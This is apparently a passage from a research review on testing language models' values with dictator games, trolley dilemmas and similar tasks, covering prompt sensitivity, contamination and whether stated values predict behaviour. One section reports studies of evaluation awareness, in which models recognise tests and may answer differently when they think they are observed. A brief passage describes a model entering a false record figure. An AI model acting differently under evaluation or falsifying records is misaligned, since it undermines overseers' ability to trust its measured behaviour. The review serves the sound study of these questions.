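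The long system prompts associated with DeepSeek and Grok made several models more generous, while Claude's had little effect. The paper is less clear about which models changed. It lists DeepSeek and Llama among those that DeepSeek's prompt made more generous, but it also describes Llama as largely unaffected by system prompts and DeepSeek as steady in every setting. It presents these results only in plots, without the underlying numbers.

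A system prompt written for a customer chatbot tells the model how to treat people, so it could reasonably have some effect on generosity even if it doesn't mention splitting money. Whether or not that explains the effect, a company that tests a model with "You are a helpful assistant." may not learn how it will behave inside a finished product.

### The order and names of the options

A researcher can change the order in which a prompt mentions a game's two actions without changing the game. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) varied this order for a prisoner's dilemma in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* They called the actions A and B, and avoided the name of the game and the words "cooperate" and "defect".

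GPT-4o chose A in 31% of trials when the prompt mentioned A first and in 75% when it mentioned A second. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, choosing A in 66% of trials when it came first and never when it came second. Asking for reasoning before the answer nearly removed the effect of order in GPT-3.5 (57% and 51%) but barely reduced it in GPT-4o, which still chose A in 25% of trials in one order and 68% in the other.

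If a researcher doesn't balance the order of the options, an order effect can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found this problem in Takemoto's first Moral Machine study. "Case 1" spared the larger group in about three quarters of the accidents that varied group size, and it spared the elderly in about the same share of those that varied age. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore spare the larger group about 75% of the time and the smaller group about 25%. Its average marginal component effect would be about 0.50, which would look like a strong preference for saving more lives. It would also seem to prefer saving the old just as strongly.

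Option labels also affected the answers. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always answered "(B)" or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

They then generated a balanced set of accidents and tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt. The versions differed in the labels, the order, the symbols separating the parts of the prompt, and details such as whether the instruction ended in a question mark. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of accidents, Llama 3 8B in 1.3%, and Llama 2 7B in none.

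These figures make the larger model look worse than it was, because one changed answer among the 15 rewordings makes an accident count as inconsistent. A model that independently changed 13% of its answers with each rewording would be fully consistent on only 0.87¹⁵, or about 12%, of the accidents. The rates for single rewordings are more informative. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 11% of its answers when the prompt used a different separator or a question mark, and 52% when the prompt used letters and reversed them. These rates include some sampling noise, since the temperature was 0.6.

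The larger models probably did not misunderstand the instructions. Oh and Demberg also tested the models on cases in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody, and the larger models reliably chose to spare everyone. Oh and Demberg conclude from the contrast with the dilemmas that the models cannot do complex moral reasoning, and that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold.

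The second conclusion is well supported for the re-examined study. The first goes further than the evidence, because Llama 3.1 70B's preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets were noticeably steadier than its preferences on the other attributes. A small bias towards a label can decide a case where the model has only a weak preference, but it is less likely to reverse a strong one.

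Swapping two options is also a fairly mild test of consistency. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas that two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, had written. In one, a woman learns of her brother's affair and must either urge him to tell his wife or keep his secret. With the temperature set to zero, which removes most sampling noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in 96.1% of dilemmas when the options were swapped, and GPT-3.5 did so in 94.8%. When the researchers also asked whether one action was better than the other, again in both orders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer to all four versions in 82.7% of dilemmas and GPT-3.5 in 68.7%. A bias toward yes or toward no may explain part of the drop, since the added questions invite a yes-or-no answer.

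### Retelling a quarrel

Longer stories give researchers more to change. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B classified each post by who was at fault (the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one) or as needing more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways.

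Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as removing a minor sentence or adding one about the weather. These changed 7.5% of verdicts. To measure noise, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also submitted each original post three times. At least one of the three verdicts differed in 4% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13% for DeepSeek, with the other two models in between. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the noise.

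That comparison slightly understates how much surface edits affect the models. Each rewritten post received a single verdict, which the researchers compared with the most common of the three original verdicts. An extra run on the unedited post would disagree with that verdict less often than the three original runs disagree among themselves, between a third and two thirds as often if only two verdicts are plausible for each post. By this estimate, noise alone would change about 1–3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, but 7.3% changed after surface edits. For DeepSeek, noise would change about 4–9%, which could explain all of the 8.2% that changed. Trivial edits therefore seem to affect some models, though not often.

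Two other rewrites, classed as changes in point of view, together changed 24.3% of verdicts. One told the story in the third person and changed 27.3%. The other kept the first person of the original forum posts and mainly removed the forum's slang, turning "AITA" (short for "Am I the asshole") into "Am I at fault". It changed 21.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally relevant, but the first-person rewrite changed verdicts without changing that perspective.

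The instructions and answer labels changed along with the story. For the original posts, the models decided whether the poster was "the asshole", and for the rewritten ones they chose among labels about who was at fault. Much of the 24.3% may therefore come from the change in the question rather than the change in narration. The six-point gap between the two rewrites is a better guide to the narrator's effect, although it may also reflect slight differences in their labels and instructions.

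Changing only the procedure had a large effect too. On 100 unaltered posts, asking the models to explain their verdict before giving it changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. That move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Giving the models only the story, with no instructions, changed 55% of verdicts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that procedure matters more than any other factor they tested, but their samples don't quite allow that comparison. For the procedural tests, they chose equal numbers of posts from each of four verdict categories. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. Verdicts change much more easily on posts where a model blames nobody or everybody, and the smaller procedural sample contained proportionally more of these posts. Surface edits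 might also have changed more than 7.5% of verdicts on that sample.

Another problem with the 55% figure is that a model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and it agreed with each of two human raters on only about half of a small validation set. It did much better at the simpler task of judging whether a reply blamed the narrator. Some of the difference is still clearly real, since models blamed only the narrator in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in 9% when they received the story alone. They gave no verdict in about a fifth of replies to the unaltered stories. People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel seldom attach a list of five verdicts, so the gentler replies may be closer to what users see.

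Reasoning before answering made little difference to how often models gave the same verdict under three procedures (verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt). Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three 67.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3.

### When the answer ought to change

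A model that always answered "half" in the dictator game would be consistent across every rewording, so researchers also need to know whether a model changes its answer when there is a reason to.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether models would switch their choice in a dilemma after bad consequences were added to the action they had chosen and good ones to the alternative. GPT-4o switched in 5.6% of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9–10%. Smaller models switched more often, Mistral 7B in 21% and Qwen2 7B in 32%. Yuan and colleagues interpret the larger models' steadiness as a leaning towards deontology rather than consequentialism.

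Some of this switching was probably instability. Qwen2 7B gave matching answers to all four question forms in fewer than half of the dilemmas, so it often changed its answer without any new consequences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer in about 4% of dilemmas when only the order differed, which suggests that the added consequences account for perhaps five or six percentage points of its switching. A model that keeps its answer isn't necessarily a deontologist, because it may have already assumed those consequences or largely ignored the added text.

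Some changes are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. In one of the Reddit posts, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety, and three of the four models blamed nobody. One rewrite replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models then blamed him. His behaviour towards his girlfriend was the same, but the new sentence is some evidence of his attitude, and a human reader might also think less of him for it.

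Across all posts, adding such a self-defence raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points. That may be reasonable too, since friends who know both people may have noticed something the post leaves out.

### Why a hundred repetitions of one prompt are not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of several models is the most generous. Each average that she records depends on how generous the model is in general, how it reacts to her particular wording, and chance. If *V*_model, *V*_wording and *V*_noise are the variances from these three sources, and she uses *n*_w wordings with *n*_r repetitions of each, then

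reliability = *V*_model / (*V*_model + *V*_wording/*n*_w + *V*_noise/(*n*_w × *n*_r)).

The result is the share of the variation in her averages that comes from real differences between the models. Repetitions reduce only the noise term, while new wordings reduce both the wording and noise terms. The table uses made-up variances of 4 for models, 6 for wording and 10 for noise.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
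|---|---|---|
| One wording, asked once | 4 / (4 + 6 + 10) | 0.20 |
| One wording, asked 100 times | 4 / (4 + 6 + 0.1) | 0.40 |
| Ten wordings, asked ten times each | 4 / (4 + 0.6 + 0.1) | 0.85 |
| 100 wordings, asked once each | 4 / (4 + 0.06 + 0.1) | 0.96 |

The last three designs need the same number of answers. Repeating one wording a million times would still leave the reliability at 0.40, because repetition does not reduce the 6 in the denominator.

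Repeating each wording makes it possible to estimate how much of the variance comes from wording and how much from sampling. Suppose that a model's averages for ten wordings have a variance of 7, and its repeated answers to any one wording have a variance of 10. An average of ten answers has a variance of 10/10 = 1 from sampling alone, so the remaining 6 is the estimated variance due to wording. Einwiller and colleagues used ten wordings and ten repetitions, which would allow this calculation, but their plots pool the answers to all the wordings. The estimate also depends on how varied the wordings are, since ten near-copies of one sentence will make a model look less sensitive to wording than it is.

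In this formula, the wording variance covers only effects that differ between models. A phrase that makes every model give $1 more doesn't change their ranking if all of them receive it, but it does distort a comparison with people who read different instructions.

Reliability in this sense also depends on how much the models differ from each other. If nearly all of them split evenly, *V*_model is close to zero, and reliability can be low even though the answers hardly vary. The standard error of a model's average is more useful for describing a single model. It is the square root of the last two terms in the denominator, which is about 2.5 for one wording asked 100 times and 0.8 for ten wordings asked ten times each.

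Averaging a model's answers over several wordings only makes sense when the wordings have the same meaning. Assigned roles don't count as extra wordings, because a role can change the question the model is answering.

### Deciding, playing a person, predicting and advising

A researcher can ask a model to divide money as itself, to play a person who divides it, to predict how people will divide it, or to advise someone who has to divide it. A model can answer these requests differently without being inconsistent. A generous person can correctly predict that strangers will be stingy, and a negotiator may bargain harder for a client than for herself. Araujo and Uhlig found that Llama 3.3 offered far more when acting for itself than it advised a human to offer.

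A model's answer can depend mostly on the character the prompt assigns it. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models play the ultimatum game as characters with one of five levels of selfishness. They based the levels on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of the tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. The proposer could split €40 evenly or keep €32 and offer €8. The models chose the even split 91% of the time at the lowest level of selfishness and 17% of the time at the highest.

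This mostly measures how well the models follow instructions, since the prompt for the highest level told them that they ruthlessly pursued their own interests. The assigned characters also explain why the models split evenly only 49% of the time across all levels, while 81% of people did so in the human study that Ferraz and colleagues used as a benchmark. Each level was used equally often, so a fifth of the artificial proposers received the ruthless prompt. A different mix of characters would have produced a different average, so the 49% doesn't measure how selfish the models are without an assigned character.

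As responders, the models accepted the €8 about 80% of the time whatever their assigned personality, but their written justifications changed with the personality. Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models adopt the language of a personality without its motives.

Another reading is that the descriptions didn't clearly favour either choice. A ruthless responder should accept because €8 is better than nothing, and a considerate one may accept because rejection would cost the proposer €32. People's acceptance did vary with personality, but the paper is inconsistent about whether more selfish people accepted more or less often. The result is good evidence that a model's stated reasons can change while its choices stay the same, but weaker evidence that the models failed to adopt their assigned roles.

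Asking a model to predict people's choices tests its assumptions about them. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) showed GPT-4, a model from 2023, the instructions of 108 dictator experiments from 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose in each. In the 94 experiments with the standard game, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% of the money on average, but the actual participants gave 30.6%.

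The table compares the predicted and actual shares of people in the 41 experiments that reported how many chose each amount.

| Choice | Predicted by GPT-4 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Gave half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Gave everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that these three choices would stand out, but it overestimated how many people would give everything and underestimated how many would give nothing. If 12 in every 100 people switched from giving nothing to giving everything, the average gift would rise by 12 percentage points, about the size of GPT-4's error.

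The model also predicted the direction of some framing effects better than their size. It correctly predicted that fewer people would give when they could also take money, but it predicted that they would give about 18% on average in those games, when they had taken about 17%. For Capraro and Vanzo's six-verb experiment, it correctly predicted that people would be most generous when the selfish action was called "steal", but it predicted that 55% would choose not to steal, and 29% did.

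The errors were not noticeably smaller for studies that had appeared online before 2021, around when GPT-4's training data ends, and so could have been included in that data. Capraro and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made the model too optimistic about people, though they did not test this.

These results don't show how GPT-4 would divide its own money. A model could split the money evenly and still correctly predict that a third of people give nothing. But prediction errors can spoil even advice intended to help. A charity that relied on GPT-4's estimates would probably budget for more donations than it received.

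### Does prompt sensitivity show that models have no values?

Oh and Demberg contrast models with people, whose values they describe as deeply held and not easily affected by small changes to a question. This contrast suggests an argument against attributing values to models at all. If a model valued saving lives, it would choose the larger group whatever the options were called, but its choice changes with the labels, so it does not have that value.

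People would fail a strict version of this test too, since they choose differently when a researcher renames a game or calls the selfish action "stealing", yet few would conclude from this that people have no values.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that words like "steal" carry moral meaning, whereas "(A)" and "BTC" do not. Oh and Demberg cite Tjuatja and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers shift with typos and similar changes, which are known to have little effect on people's answers. The comparison with human framing effects therefore excuses only some of the models' sensitivity, although the order of options also affects people's answers to questionnaires.

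The argument also assumes that a model cannot have both a preference and a bias. The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Herr and colleagues is a good test of this assumption because it varied both the order of the letters and which letter meant cooperation. GPT-4o cooperated in 75% of trials when A was the cooperative action and in 69% when B was, an average of 72%. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 75% and 25%, an average of 50%. Changing the order shifted how often the models chose A by similar amounts, 44 points for GPT-4o and 50 for Llama. But after averaging out the effects of order and letter, GPT-4o still leaned towards cooperation and Llama showed no preference, a difference that could not be inferred from the size of the order effect alone.

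Herr and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's preference to a tendency to choose the action with the largest possible joint gain, and they dispute earlier descriptions of models as cooperative. Half of their prompts also told the model to put the common gain first. The 72% therefore doesn't measure how cooperative GPT-4o is by default, though an order effect can't explain it.

Averaging can cancel a bias, but it can also hide a real difference. Llama 3.3 offers 92% when it plays for itself and 20% when it advises someone else. The average, 56%, describes its behavior in neither role, so reporting the two offers separately is more accurate. If such a model has anything like a value, it can't simply be "generosity", because that would not explain why it offers so much less when somebody else's money is at stake.

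Prompt sensitivity is a good reason to reject a claim about a model's values that rests on one prompt. It is also a good reason to doubt that Llama 2 7B had any preferences in the Moral Machine, since changing the labels reversed nearly all the preferences it appeared to have. It counts much less against Llama 3.1 70B's preference for saving more lives, or against the even splits of Claude and DeepSeek, which hardly changed when the researchers varied the amount, unit or wording. Those even splits may still come from a crude rule of always answering "half", which would be just as steady.

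## Whether models recognise the test

A model can also give consistent answers because the question was in its training data, which researchers call contamination. The dictator game and the trolley problem are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, since they appear in textbooks, journal articles and online discussions, usually with their results. A contaminated model may reproduce a known answer without reasoning from the prompt.

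Evaluation awareness is a separate problem from recognising a particular game. A model may identify a prompt as a test, whether or not it recognises which one, and answer differently from how it would in ordinary use. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model may recognise the dictator game but treat the prompt as a student's homework question, or it may identify an unfamiliar story about two strangers dividing moon rocks as a test.

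### What a model may have read

Contamination doesn't favour any one answer, because the literature on each game contains several. For the dictator game, these include giving nothing, giving the human average and splitting evenly. In the prisoner's dilemma that Neuman and colleagues used, six of the eight models defected straight away, Meta AI switched to defection after correcting its analysis of the payoffs, and Mistral declined to choose. Yet all eight predicted that responders in the ultimatum game would reject very unequal offers. Neuman and colleagues infer that the models encode both the formal incentives and the documented norms of fairness. Textbooks cover both, so neither answer is much evidence of the models' own preferences.

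The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a game is to ask it. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) asked models to state the instructions of the 11–20 game, in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) instead showed models the instructions of several games and asked them to name each one. It did this in separate sessions from play, so that the question could not influence the models' choices. A correct name shows that a model knows the game, but not that it used this knowledge when it played. A wrong name is weak evidence that the model does not know the game, since it may draw on text that it cannot identify.

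Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for contamination with four questionnaires on personality, values and morality rather than games. When the researchers hid an item's key word, the models restored it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79% of the time. The models also matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly (averaging 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the better models could choose answers to produce a score the researchers specified.

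Only a model's ability to fill in hidden words is good evidence that it remembers a questionnaire, and some of those words are easy to guess. Anyone can see that an item about being "reserved" concerns extraversion, and can use this to fake a score, without remembering the questionnaire. When Han and colleagues gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models wrote items that were on average no closer to the originals than a general definition of the trait.

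### New stories and altered payoffs

A parallel form keeps the structure of a task and changes its surface. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presented the prisoner's dilemma as an investment game. If both players choose project green, they earn 5 points each, and if both choose project blue, they earn 3 each. If they choose differently, the player who chose blue earns 7 and the other earns 2. The colours don't indicate which choice is cooperative, but a model could still recognise the game from the order of the payoffs.

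*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) retells the trolley problem as an airplane crash. The paper's classic version of the problem is unusually easy to recognise, because the person who arranged for the lone workman to be on the side track is called "Mrs. Foot", a reference to Philippa Foot. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to generate new dilemmas automatically, so that researchers don't have to keep disguising old ones.

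Researchers can check whether a disguise has worked by counting how often a model's written reasoning names the original game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) did this with tic-tac-toe played under rewritten rules. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro named the game consistently under every disguise. Under one disguise, GPT-5.4 named the game less often than several smaller models, although it played at least as well as they did. These counts are minimum estimates, because a model may recognise a game without saying so.

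A model may change its answer when the story changes even if it wasn't relying on memory. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A researcher therefore needs to test several familiar wordings and several new stories. If answers agree within each group but differ between the groups, recognition is a likely cause.

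Altering the payoffs is a stronger check because it can make the remembered answer wrong. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a similar case from tests of whether a model can follow another person's false beliefs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it.

Bin Tareaf applied this idea to economic games, using 12 open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. In his altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 of the 100 points. A responder who wants as many points as possible should reject anything below 40, whereas people in the ordinary game tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. These two rules differ only for offers between 30 and 40. At first each model played both roles, and seven of nine models never faced such an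 offer. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, in twenty games each.

Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, put its threshold in the right place. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models moved their thresholds in the right direction, and two moved them in the wrong direction, including Qwen2.5-14B, whose threshold fell from 33 to 10. Three didn't move theirs, and three had no clear threshold in the altered game. Qwen3-8B, one of these last three, accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, which fits neither memory of the original game nor calculation.

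The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the altered game, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because the model used the human threshold and gave up points by doing so.

That interpretation assumes that the model cares only about its own points. A responder might instead value each of the proposer's points at an eighth of one of its own. If a rejected proposer gets nothing, accepting 33 is worth 33 + 67/8, or about 41.4, to this responder, which is more than the 40 it gets for rejecting. Accepting 30 is worth 30 + 70/8, or about 38.8, which is less. In the ordinary game this responder would accept any offer, so it would have no threshold there either.

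A slightly considerate responder with no memory of the literature could therefore behave just like Qwen3-32B. Raising the payment for rejection to 60 would distinguish the two explanations. The considerate responder would reject offers below about 54 points, while a memorised threshold would stay near 30.

The experiment provides little evidence about today's largest models. Bin Tareaf also switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill's success suggests that reasoning may matter, though one model isn't enough to establish this.

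### Games that nobody had played

Another way to rule out remembered results is to use games for which none exist. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) starts from an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played in pairs. Each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets *S* and the defector gets *T*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *S* is below 5 and *T* is above 10, but for other values cooperation can be the better choice. The visitors played 121 versions, with *S* from 0 to 10 and *T* from 5 to 15.

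Cera Palatsi and colleagues had small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models play the same games. Across the 121 versions of the games, Llama's cooperation rates correlated with people's at 0.89. The rates predicted by the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, correlated with people's at 0.78. Qwen's rates correlated more strongly with the equilibrium (0.93) than with people's (0.79).

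The researchers then let both *S* and *T* range from 0 to 20, which gave 441 games, 320 of them outside the human experiment. Llama played each game 20 times. In both the new games and the old ones, it mostly cooperated when *S* was at least as large as *T*.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that Llama was not just repeating memorised results. Nobody had played the new games, and the three models behaved differently although they had trained on similar text. The first reason rules out copied results, but Llama could still have learned a rule from the original study. That study identified a group of "envious" players who cooperate exactly when *S* is at least as large as *T*, and a model that had learned this rule could apply it to any numbers. The second reason is even weaker, because models may retain different things from similar text.

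Llama's match with people, a correlation of 0.89, also depended on a carefully tuned procedure. The researchers removed words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" because they led the models to fall back on memorised game theory. Llama's short answers were almost random, and its choices came to resemble people's only after it had reasoned through guided steps and a second model had discarded illogical replies.

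The paper has no human results for the 320 new games, so Llama's predictions for them are untested. Cera Palatsi and colleagues publicly registered their plan so that a later experiment can test the predictions. Some of the games would be quite informative. For example, when *S* and *T* are both 20, each player cooperates 60% of the time in equilibrium, but Llama's pattern suggests a higher rate.

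In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) did test their predictions on people. They designed 883,320 games based on the 11–20 game, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people each play one. GPT-4o predicted the choices by playing a mixture of characters who reasoned to different depths about the other player. Manning and Horton had chosen the mixture months earlier, using fewer than 200 human choices from the original 11–20 game.

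With the characters, GPT-4o assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability on average as it did without them, and 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did. Remembered results can't explain this, since almost all of the games were new. But the study tested how well GPT-4o simulates people, so it doesn't show how the model would choose for itself.

### Taking the prompt for a test

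People often behave better when they think someone is watching, which is sometimes called the Hawthorne effect. Evaluation awareness is only partly similar. An experimenter can hide people's choices from view, as Hoffman and her colleagues did with envelopes, but with a model the task itself may reveal that it is a test, because hardly anyone seriously asks a chatbot how much of $10 it would give a stranger.

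The direction of the effect is also less predictable for models than for people. Someone with a reputation to protect has a reason to be generous in public, whereas a model that takes a prompt for a test might write what a grader would approve of, give the textbook solution, or treat the choice as harmless because nothing real depends on it.

Experiments with harmful requests suggest that the direction does vary. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered three open-weight models so that they reasoned more or less often about being tested. When a harmful task was plainly hypothetical, more awareness made the models more likely to comply. When the task had realistic details, the effect depended on the model, and reducing awareness doubled Qwen3's compliance rate. We can't infer from these results whether awareness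 would make a model give more or less in a dictator game.

When asked directly, current models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the newest in each family scored highest. The newest of the 12 models date from March 2026, so later ones may well do better.

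The wording of the question matters here too. For two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the likely motive was to measure its performance. But when asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it nearly always chose the benchmark.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues regard such scores as an upper bound on how often models recognise a test, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise. How often models mention being tested without being asked gives a lower bound. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models without written reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time but did not obviously behave as though they were unaware.

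None of these measurements covers economic games or the trolley problem. The transcripts of Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues include ten items from MoralExceptQA, a set of questions about when it is acceptable to break a rule, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often frontier models recognise these games and dilemmas as tests, or of whether that changes their answers. Models would probably recognise most of them because the prompts look so unlike ordinary requests, but recognising a test may not change how a model answers.

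A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap. One group of prompts would present the usual dictator game. A second would present the same choice as an ordinary work task, such as dividing an unexpected $10 refund between the assistant's client and a supplier with no claim to the money. A third would repeat the refund task but state that it is a test. In a separate conversation, the researcher would ask the model which prompts looked like tests.

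Because the second and third groups would read the same story, the difference between them would measure the effect of telling the model about the test. That effect might differ from the effect of a suspicion the model forms by itself. Bin Tareaf's study has a comparable condition for contamination, in which the prompt names the game.

### Does familiarity discredit the answer?

A defender of these tests could reply that a language model can only learn human norms from text. People also learn from parents, teachers and stories that they should share, and nobody dismisses their generosity for that reason. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi, an early system trained on examples of moral judgement, called diverting the trolley "ok". Any moral view Delphi had must have come from its training text, so rejecting every answer with a source in the training data would rule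 out in advance that a model could have values.

A familiar question is a poor way to find out whether a model has learned a norm or only an answer, even though the origin of an answer doesn't discredit it. If a model that has learned the norm and a model that has only memorised the discussion both give the expected answer to the footbridge case 95% of the time, that answer provides no evidence either way. If the first model gives the expected answer 90% of the time in an unfamiliar case with the same structure, and the second 50%, each expected answer multiplies the odds that the model has learned the norm by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five independent ones multiply the odds by about 19.

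Text describes what people ought to do, what they actually do, and what fictional characters say they would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates these by asking a model whether an act is right, what it predicts people would do, and what it would do itself. A model could learn from text to answer all three questions without its judgment of what is right affecting its choices.

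*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) gives an example of such a separation. In one scenario, a small model called OLMo 3 7B consistently judged that an employee should make an honest entry in a record. When the prompt told the model that it was the employee, it entered a false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. OLMo had evidently learned the norm well enough to apply it to someone else, but a single scenario doesn't show how common the separation is.

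## Whether answers predict what a model does in other tasks

Researchers need many measurements of a model's answers and actions to find out how often the two diverge, as they did for OLMo 3. They also have to decide what to compare. In studies of people, they usually correlate scores across individuals.

Researchers who study models can substitute for a sample of individuals in several ways. They can test many models and check whether those with the highest scores on a questionnaire behave accordingly in a practical task. They can study one model and check whether it works harder for the outcomes it says it prefers. Or they can use a model's choices in one task to estimate how much it values another player's money, then use that estimate to predict its behaviour in a different task. This last test is the most demanding because the prediction has to get the size of the behaviour right as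 well as its direction.

### One formula for short tasks and games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts, reports a calculation of this kind for three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model completed fifteen sets of elicitation tasks, which are short, isolated choices meant to measure a preference. Ten sets came from research with people, and five were new. In some tasks, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between tokens for itself and a donation to an environmental organisation.

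Each model also played three games against a single partner, for one to five rounds. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and picked a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was the player's contribution. In the collective-risk game, both players could lose part of the tokens they had kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold. In the common-pool game, the number was the effort a player put into harvesting a shared stock. The stock yielded less per unit when both players harvested heavily, and it could collapse. Choices in each game also changed an environmental score, which never counted towards anyone's earnings.

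Abels and colleagues described the models' preferences in both settings with the same formula. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *nE*, where *m* + |*q*| + *n* = 1.

*X* is the model's own money, *Y* is the partner's money and *E* is the environmental score. The weights *m*, *q* and *n* measure how much money, equality and the environment influence the model's choices relative to each other. A negative *q* means that the model favors unequal outcomes. The altruism share *a* divides the weight on money between the two players. If *a* is 0, only the model's own money counts, and if *a* is 0.5, both players' money counts equally. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this one gives the same weight to being ahead of the partner and being behind.

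Suppose the public goods game lasts one round, has no environmental effects, and returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player for each token contributed. The partner contributes 5. A model that contributes *x* ends with 14 − 0.4*x* tokens, and the partner ends with 8 + 0.8*x*. If equality has no weight, each token the model contributes changes the bracket in the formula by 1.2*a* − 0.4, so the model should contribute everything if *a* is above one third and nothing if *a* is below it. The model ends with 10 tokens and the partner with 16 if *a* is 0.5, compared with 14 and 8 if *a* is 0.

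A model may fail to choose the best option by its own standards. For example, a model that ignores later rounds in the common-pool game could look indifferent to the environment when it only failed to foresee that the stock would collapse. Abels and colleagues therefore also estimated how consistently each model chose, how far it looked ahead, how much it discounted later rounds, whether it tended to repeat its last action, and how often it seemed to choose at random.

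With no assigned character, all three models had an *a* of about 0.5 in the elicitation tasks, so they favoured a larger total whoever received it, but their *a* was close to zero in all three games. They put a high weight on the environment in the elicitation tasks and a lower weight on it in every game. Their weight on equality was close to zero in both settings.

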